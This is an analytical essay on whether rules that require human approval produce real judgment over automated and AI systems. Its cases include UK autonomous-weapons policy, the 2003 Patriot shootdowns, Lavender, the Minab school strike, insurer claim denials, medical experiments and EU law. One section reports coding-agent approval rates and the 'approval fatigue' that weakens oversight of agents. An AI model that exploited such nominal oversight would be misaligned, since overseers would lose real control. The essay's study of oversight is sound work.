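Britain published its policy of "context-appropriate human involvement" on 15 June 2022, and the first complaints came quickly. In a statement published as Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the ministry's recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable, but warned that the phrase "could mean almost anything". They wanted the policy to mention control over how long and over what area a weapon operates, and an understanding of what would trigger an attack. They also noted that the policy did not indicate whether a machine would be allowed to identify people and fire on them automatically.

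In September a member of the House of Lords asked how the ministry planned to elaborate on the phrase, so that officers would know which weapons and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie replied for the ministry that officials were exploring how to put the policy into practice, including through "further elaboration" of the concept (Goldie (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons*). She added that serving military lawyers review each new weapon and that their assessments inform the instructions for using it. The meaning of "context-appropriate" may therefore be set separately for each weapon, in instructions the public does not see.

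The House of Commons got no clearer an answer the following year, when Theresa Villiers, a former cabinet minister, asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control. Forces News' *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems* records his reply that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". He did not say whether that ever meant direct control. He also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

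That assurance is hard to assess because "fully autonomous" had lost its official meaning. An earlier British doctrine document had reserved the term for machines able to understand "higher-level intent", a test that perhaps no weapon could meet. The ministry later withdrew the document. Meanwhile the Royal Navy was using Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles. Once someone switches it to automatic mode, it can find, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision, according to Watts. Phalanx could count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the American definition, yet a British minister could truthfully say it was not "fully" autonomous.

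In evidence to a Lords committee that spent 2023 studying AI in weapons, Watts called the American standard "possibly elastic", but still recommended that Britain adopt a definition of autonomous weapons close to the American one and publish more about what operators do. The committee called on the government to proceed with caution and ensure democratic oversight of these weapons. The government replied that its approach was already cautious throughout, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*.

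The ministry's most substantial later guidance, JSP 936, came in 2024. It set out who must assess a project's risks and who must approve it, which partly answered the peer's question about operational guidance. But it left the level of human involvement dependent on context. In January 2026, the ministry named 26 companies that would develop AI for Asgard, its targeting programme meant to help soldiers find and strike targets faster and at greater distances. The ministry was still using the 2022 phrase at that point. The campaign group Drone Wars UK called the phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness" in *Killing By Code*.

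In a May 2026 interview, Al Carns, then UK armed forces minister, said he always insisted on a human in the loop but wanted the option of removing that person "when required", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. He also said this did not contradict official policy, according to in.gr's Greek-language report *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026).

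Carns was probably right about the policy. The 2022 text lets people control a weapon by setting its limits in advance, so it never required someone to approve each target. The Financial Times also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. That would go further, because the policy opposes weapons that operate without it. But an official who set a search area and a time limit could call that involvement, and the policy contains no test for whether it was enough.

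Britain's government has since changed, but the new one has committed even more strongly to the country's ambitions for military AI, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. Campaigners now scrutinise the ministry's record-keeping as well as its promises. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises its failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, even the ministry would struggle to check whether the human involvement in its strikes had been appropriate.

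### Hidden discipline or no discipline

Defenders of the standards can argue that they influence weapons early, during design and classified review, where the public would not see their effects. The drones on the market are consistent with this. AeroVironment and Anduril both sell weapons capable of more autonomy than their operators normally use. The presidential memorandum ordering a new American directive also aims to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase Gallego quoted to Hegseth. This suggests that the existing standards have some effect, since presidents do not usually act to remove barriers that have none.

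But something other than the standard could explain each of these facts. Just Security attributes much of the restraint to technical weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking and unexpected interactions with the surroundings. Commanders also dislike weapons that might hit their own troops. The barriers the memorandum refers to may have been slow tests and paperwork, which would delay a weapon whatever the directive said about judgment.

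There is no public case of officials holding back a weapon that worked, was lawful and had a willing buyer because it left people too little judgment. Such a case would best support the defenders. The nearest British example of a cancelled weapon is Fire Shadow, an attack drone that Britain developed and planned to send to Afghanistan in 2012. Britain cancelled the deployment over doubts about the drone's technical reliability, and the ministry later ended the programme at a reported loss of £95 million. This example does not support the defenders, because it predates the 2022 policy and an unreliable weapon would have been a bad purchase under any policy.

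Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update of the American directive, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the next update because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. His prediction is reasonable, but it depends on the military's own interests. A standard of human judgment matters most when those interests conflict with it, as with a reliable weapon that kills people without anyone considering whether it should. Horowitz also thought Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of the human into law.

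The standards do have some binding force. An American official who fielded an autonomous weapon without the required review or a waiver would break a rule that an investigator could check. The tests, the training and the limits on time and area may well have changed designs. But these constraints come mostly from the specific requirements around the standard, which could have the same effect if the directive never mentioned appropriate judgment. The evidence that the phrase itself constrains anyone is weaker. American doctrine could include the possibility of AI starting attacks, and a British minister could propose taking humans out of the loop, without either government having to change the wording of its standard.

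Secrecy also prevents the standards from improving as standards usually do. If reviewers have refused weapons, the next designer could learn from their reasons, but only by reading them. Classified precedents may circulate inside the Pentagon, but Congress, allies and suppliers cannot use them to work out what "appropriate" requires.

The two governments could publish more without revealing much. The United States has already explained to the experts in Geneva how operators work with C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at U.S. bases. A yearly count of weapons reviewed, refused, altered and waived would reveal less than that presentation did. The governments would still need to give some reasons for the decisions, because twelve approvals out of twelve could mean that the reviewers approve whatever they receive, or that engineers have learned what the reviewers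 will reject.

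## Whether required approval produces real judgment

An approval rule improves decisions only if the approver assesses what they are approving. Accident investigators and reporters have described soldiers, intelligence officers and doctors who had only seconds to make that assessment or could not see the facts that mattered. Experiments have found similarly weak assessment by people under much less pressure. But some kinds of review do work, and a law could require several of the features that seem to make them effective.

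### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice from a machine. For example, a hospital clerk might release a fraudulent invoice because the software marked the supplier as verified, even though the company name was misspelt. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The same clerk might overlook a duplicate invoice because the software usually catches duplicates.

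*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured omission errors among students monitoring gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students without a computer aid noticed 97 percent of the events that needed a response. Students with the aid noticed only 59 percent of those events when the aid failed to flag them.

Approvers may miss problems partly because real problems are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. An approver whose machine is usually right also has few errors to find, so making the machine more reliable may make the approver less attentive.

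Time pressure and missing information make this worse. An approver often sees the machine's conclusion without the evidence behind it, and must either accept the conclusion or redo the work. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. They also cite an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they are most needed.

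Approvers also tend to get more blame for delaying than for approving. Suppose a clerk handles 1,000 invoices, five of them fraudulent. If the clerk holds 20 invoices and catches four of the frauds, 16 honest suppliers will complain about late payment. A clerk who approves everything gets no complaints that week and is right 99.5 percent of the time. When the frauds are discovered, that clerk can point out that the software had passed them too.

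### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for an incoming missile, sent an electronic query asking the object to identify itself and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), and fired in self-defence.

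The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, several times longer than the warship's crew had in the earlier example, but they had little to base a judgment on. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. The ministry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

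Another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired without a separate decision to shoot. Unlike the crew that hit the Tornado, which had approved an attack on the wrong object, this crew had not realised that its order would amount to approval.

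The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The system and the crews' training were therefore designed for many incoming missiles, but nearly everything overhead was friendly.

Patriot's classification software followed rules that engineers wrote, so these deaths are evidence about automation in general, not about modern AI. They show that a person's power to refuse does little if the machine supplies nearly all the information that person could use to justify refusing.

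### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. His article, *"Lavender"*, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. Officers reportedly checked mainly that the target was a man. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

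The officers also said that an internal check of several hundred cases had found Lavender wrong in about 10 percent of them. If that rate held for everyone on the list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Confirming that a target was male would have caught hardly any of those errors, since a civilian man would pass. At 20 seconds each, officers could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours.

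The Israeli military disputes the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and military directives.

No public investigation has settled the dispute. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer's account of his own work, so it may not be typical. The two sides agree that a person had to approve each target but disagree about what that person did. A law that required only approval would not have resolved that disagreement, because the military would have complied with it under either account.

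### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

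The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

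Staff at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, planned it with Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in minutes. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

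Specialists such as imagery analysts and lawyers normally examine a target before a strike. Each may reasonably have assumed that someone earlier had confirmed what the building was. The Pentagon also had teams that mapped civilian life around targets, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. That team did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

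The published evidence does not show that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting describes AI as part of a larger human process, and that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said humans kept final authority over targets. If the anonymous officials are right, AI contributed indirectly by speeding up the work and giving people false confidence that the data had been checked. The database error came first and could have led to the same strike without AI.

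The investigation's findings could change this account, but the Pentagon appears not to have released them as of late November. In October its leaders planned to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Both chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill would force disclosure.

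A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab school strike was a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The White House replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Minab is a harder case for approval rules than the Patriot shootdowns, because nobody had to decide in a minute. The school was a fixed building on a list that people had prepared in advance. Another approval just before launch would have helped only if the approver had looked at recent images or had access to the analyst's 2019 note. More automation might have helped as much. Some targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg, in the report carried by NDTV, that software could compare proposed targets with public sites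 such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks targets for reasons to disqualify them, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies.

### Doctors who sign insurance denials

American health insurance has had a form of approval rule for years. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

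*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described how the insurer Cigna handled some of these reviews. Its system, PxDx, compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and let doctors reject mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a single month, including a claim for a $350 vitamin D test for a physician with bone pain.

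At that speed, doctors would have spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials. Automation bias hardly explains this, since a doctor who never opens a file has no contrary evidence to overlook. A former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit." The process made the approval nominal, and the insurer saved money on each denial.

Cigna told ProPublica, which published the investigation with the Capitol Forum, that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that PxDx was meant to speed up payment of routine claims. Cigna has since said that the review happens only after treatment and that most patients pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Cigna puts PxDx denials at about 1 percent of its claims, Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging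 it used an algorithm* reported. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". If the tool only matches codes, that answers the charge that AI denied the claims but does not explain what a doctor contributed in 1.2 seconds.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their health plans promised a medical director's review (NFP, 2025). In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case, including every claim by three patients whose bills, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx. It let the others pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duties in running their plans. At that stage a judge asks only whether a claim is plausible, as Courthouse News noted. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).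 No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors meaningfully reviewed the patients' bills.

The case against UnitedHealth concerns a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database to predict how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for almost a year of further care until he died. His estate sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company let the tool's predictions override doctors' judgment.

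UnitedHealth told reporters in 2023 that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company does not use it to decide coverage. The company said it bases those decisions on the patient's plan and on the criteria of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

The lawsuit is the source of an often-repeated claim that the tool has a 90 percent error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that the complaint alleges about 90 percent of denials were reversed when patients appealed, but only 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other 99,800 denials might include thousands of wrongful ones or very few.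 The article also cites a federal investigation in which insurers using naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, reversed 97 percent of appealed denials of nursing care. The rate for all appealed denials of nursing care was about 95 percent, so frequent reversal was not unique to naviHealth.

The evidence about incentives is more directly relevant to whether people exercised judgment. Internal documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the tool predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. An employee with that target would need courage to disagree with the prediction, no matter how much time they had.

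The judge let claims for breach of contract go ahead in February 2025. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and on "whether it was designed to supplant physician decision-making", according to The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). It denied requests for the company's financial data about the tool and for documents on staff incentives. By October the case was moving towards a decision on whether the plaintiffs can represent a larger class, but the court had made no finding on how the tool was used. Several states have meanwhile passed laws on insurers' use of AI.

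### What experiments have found

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compared 41 policies that call for such oversight with the research on how people use algorithmic tools. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

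Later medical experiments support Green's doubts about the reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists classified correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
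|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. A rule requiring expert approval would still have let many errors through.

Training people to use AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after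 statistical adjustment. The sample was small, and written cases leave out the patient, whose condition might have alerted a doctor to the error.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments covering many tasks. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone. When the AI was better, people sometimes overruled it when it was right. An approver can therefore lower average accuracy and still be worth having if they catch the occasional error that would have killed someone.

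The best evidence that human review can work alongside AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial included more than 100,000 women. For about half of them, software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. For the other women, two radiologists read every image without AI. The trial compared how many cancers appeared between screenings, since these are often ones that screening missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the AI group did at least as well. An earlier analysis found that the arrangement cut readings by 44 percent.

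The radiologists in the trial saw the image itself, had trained for years to read it, and did not have to approve every image in the same way. By contrast, doctors at Cigna did not open the files, and the Patriot crew could not see the aircraft.

### How often people approve what coding agents ask

Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, probably now produce the largest record of people approving AI actions. Many ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who get many of these requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. They also cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

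Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission requests. This rate may suggest nominal approval but does not prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 95 percent of requests if 95 percent were harmless. The roughly 70 requests that users refuse in every 1,000 might include all the dangerous ones or none of them, and readers cannot tell which from the published rate.

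Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead, which moved them from in the loop to on the loop. Whether they caught more mistakes that way is unknown. Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in showing that people can safely give it more freedom, though its 93 percent figure reflects poorly on its own approval requests.

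### Conditions for better approval

Defenders of approval rules can reply that most of these cases show approval done badly. A surgeon who skips a checklist does not give the hospital a reason to abolish checklists. On this view, the law should also regulate how people approve, by setting a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, requiring written reasons, and testing approvers with planted errors.

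A minimum time would at least rule out the worst practices. If Cigna's doctors had needed to spend two minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, the work would have taken 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 30 doctors over those two months. The insurer might then have decided that many of the denials were not worth the cost. But a minimum time would not ensure that approvers read the file, since they could leave it open while answering email.

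Requiring people to think before they see or accept the machine's answer seems to help more. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced but did not eliminate people's reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that designs for user satisfaction would tend to remove them.

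The evidence suggests that the effect of requiring written reasons depends on who has to write them. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance, and those students made fewer errors of omission and commission. But in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment by Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels on images, participants accepted more wrong labels when they had to correct each error they flagged. A rule that requires reasons only for refusal would also make approval easier than refusal. Requiring reasons for both would remove that difference, but approvers could paste in the same sentence each time or have an AI system write it.

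Planted errors are the most promising of these measures because they show whether the approver notices errors. Suppose the hospital plants 20 fraudulent invoices among the 5,000 that a clerk handles in a month. If the clerk stops 18 of them, the hospital has good evidence that the clerk is really checking. If the clerk stops only six, the hospital knows that the checking is poor, even though the approval log looks perfect in both cases. The planted invoices also make bad invoices less rare, which counters the tendency to miss rare targets that Wolfe and colleagues measured. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) reports that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and tell screeners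 whether they spotted them.

The method is limited because the clerk may learn to recognise the fakes, and the fakes can resemble only frauds that somebody has already thought of. In a weapons system, an operator might dismiss a real alarm as a test, so the armed forces would have to plant errors in exercises or at the planning stage. A false entry in a practice list of targets could have tested whether anyone at Central Command checked the list against recent images.

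Most of this evidence comes from students, online volunteers and narrow visual tasks. No published trial seems to have compared a legal approval rule with and without these safeguards in a working bank, insurer or army. The safeguards also make approval slower and more expensive, so the case for applying them to a short list of serious actions is stronger than the case for applying them to every action.

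### Whether flexible standards avoid the problem

Defenders of a flexible standard argue that it lets an organisation have people exercise judgment earlier, when they have more time. The organisation can also drop an approval step that adds nothing and spend the money on better tests.

But people who exercise judgment earlier also depend on machines and databases. At Minab the fatal mistake came at the planning stage, which American and British officials regard as a good place for human judgment. The planners worked from a false record under pressure to finish quickly. Senior officials who review a new weapon may read a summary of test results without looking for what the tests left out. People who supervise a system instead of approving its actions face long stretches when nothing goes wrong, so they can easily miss the rare failure.

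Under a flexible standard, a court can at least treat a careless approval as a breach. A judge could find that a 1.2-second review was not appropriate medical judgment, but could not find a breach of a rule that required only a doctor's signature if the doctor had signed. This advantage depends on the case reaching someone independent, and no case under the Pentagon's standard has.

Approval rules have the advantage of producing evidence. Reporters could calculate how fast Cigna's doctors worked because the company kept records of individual denials. If Cigna's duty had been to exercise appropriate judgment over its claims system as a whole, it might have met that duty with an annual meeting, which would have left no time per denial to measure.

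## How civilian law already requires human involvement

European, British and Californian laws call for people to take part in automated decisions about jobs, loans and medical care. Some use flexible standards, others use approval rules, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act uses both. The table lists the laws' dates of application as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Main demand | Form | Applies from |
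|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | No important decision "based solely on automated processing", with three exceptions | A ban whose boundary courts have had to define | 25 May 2018 |
| California's law on medical-necessity denials | A licensed clinician makes the decision | Approval rule | 1 January 2025 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards for important decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | Flexible standard | 5 February 2026 |
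| California's privacy regulations | Notice and other rights when no qualified person reviews the output | A list of conditions, some of them flexible | 1 January 2027 |
| California's Senate Bill 947 | No dismissal or discipline by software alone | Approval rule with a flexible trigger | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(1) to (4) | Oversight "commensurate" with the risks | Flexible standard | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
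| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people verify certain biometric identifications | Approval rule with a flexible exception | 2 December 2027 |

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps to control a medical device. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

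The developer must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the customer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias.

These paragraphs do not require a person to approve each output. A tool that ranks 2,000 job applicants could comply if recruiters were able to understand and overrule its rankings, even if they rarely did. The Pentagon's directive similarly requires a design that lets people exercise judgment. Article 26 of the AI Act goes further by requiring the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

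The mention of automation bias may achieve little by itself. A developer could try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, but the doctors in Pakistan followed a chatbot's wrong advice even after training. The flexible wording helps because a regulator could reject the warning as inadequate and ask for a better design.

No regulator can do so yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law signed on 8 July postponed it. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in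 November 2027 and keep using it for years without the article applying.

Engineers may settle much of what "commensurate" means before any judge does. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, report that the European technical standard on human oversight was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and that the standards bodies aimed to finish it in the last quarter of the year. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The Commission must also publish guidelines on the article. In Kaplow's terms, some of the content of this flexible legal standard would then be set before companies act, as it is with a rule.

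### Two people for each match

Article 14(5) contains an approval rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose a football club uses software to scan for banned fans, and it produces 100 false matches in a season. Two guards check every match, and each wrongly confirms 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly confirm only about four, so the club will turn away about four innocent fans. If the second guard repeats the first guard's answer, the club will turn away 20. Even with careful guards, the figure would probably lie in between, because a close resemblance will confuse both of them. Requiring the guards to check "separately" is therefore as important as requiring two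 of them.

According to Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences. The two people may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Under the recital, it could be enough for the system to record their separate checks automatically.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result. A regulator who found only one name beside a match could quickly show a breach. But the logs need not record how long each person looked or whether the second had seen the first one's answer, so a regulator would need other evidence to prove that the second person had copied the first.

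The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to arrest or deportation. It does not apply to these uses if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The football club might therefore need two people to confirm a match before turning away a fan, while the police outside could need only one before detaining him. "Disproportionate" is a flexible test, but at least legislators apply it in advance, so an individual officer cannot invoke it on the spot.

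### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so it has the longest record of any law in the table. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice reads this right as a ban. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on contract or consent must still let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

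The seemingly clear word "solely" leaves an obvious way around the ban. A bank whose software refuses loans could hire a clerk to press a button after each refusal, then argue that the decision was no longer solely automated. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require the human role to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

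Courts in the Netherlands considered this boundary in a case brought by drivers whom the ride-hailing company Uber had barred from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that software detected suspicious behaviour, specialist staff then investigated, and two employees had to agree before it permanently barred a driver. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted that people had made the decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It was not convinced that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not explained their qualifications or shown that they had spoken to the drivers.

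The Uber case suggests that requiring two approvers would not have changed the outcome, since the company claimed to have two already. It also shows how a court can assess human judgment without direct access to anyone's thoughts. The judges asked what the staff knew and had done, and Uber lost because it could not give a good enough account.

Regulators have had easier cases, in which a procedure or an explanation was missing and they did not have to assess how carefully a person had considered a decision. Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because riders had no proper way to get a person to reconsider an algorithm's decisions about them. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals of credit card applications.

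### The SCHUFA judgment

A company can also try to avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between two organisations. The Court of Justice ruled on this on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered the score.

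SCHUFA's position was that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court disagreed in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score that predicts whether someone will repay.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score entirely by automated means.
3. The score significantly affected the woman, because the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

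The Court concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would owe people no explanation if it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judgment did not make all credit scoring unlawful, since the Wiesbaden court still had to consider whether German law validly authorised it.

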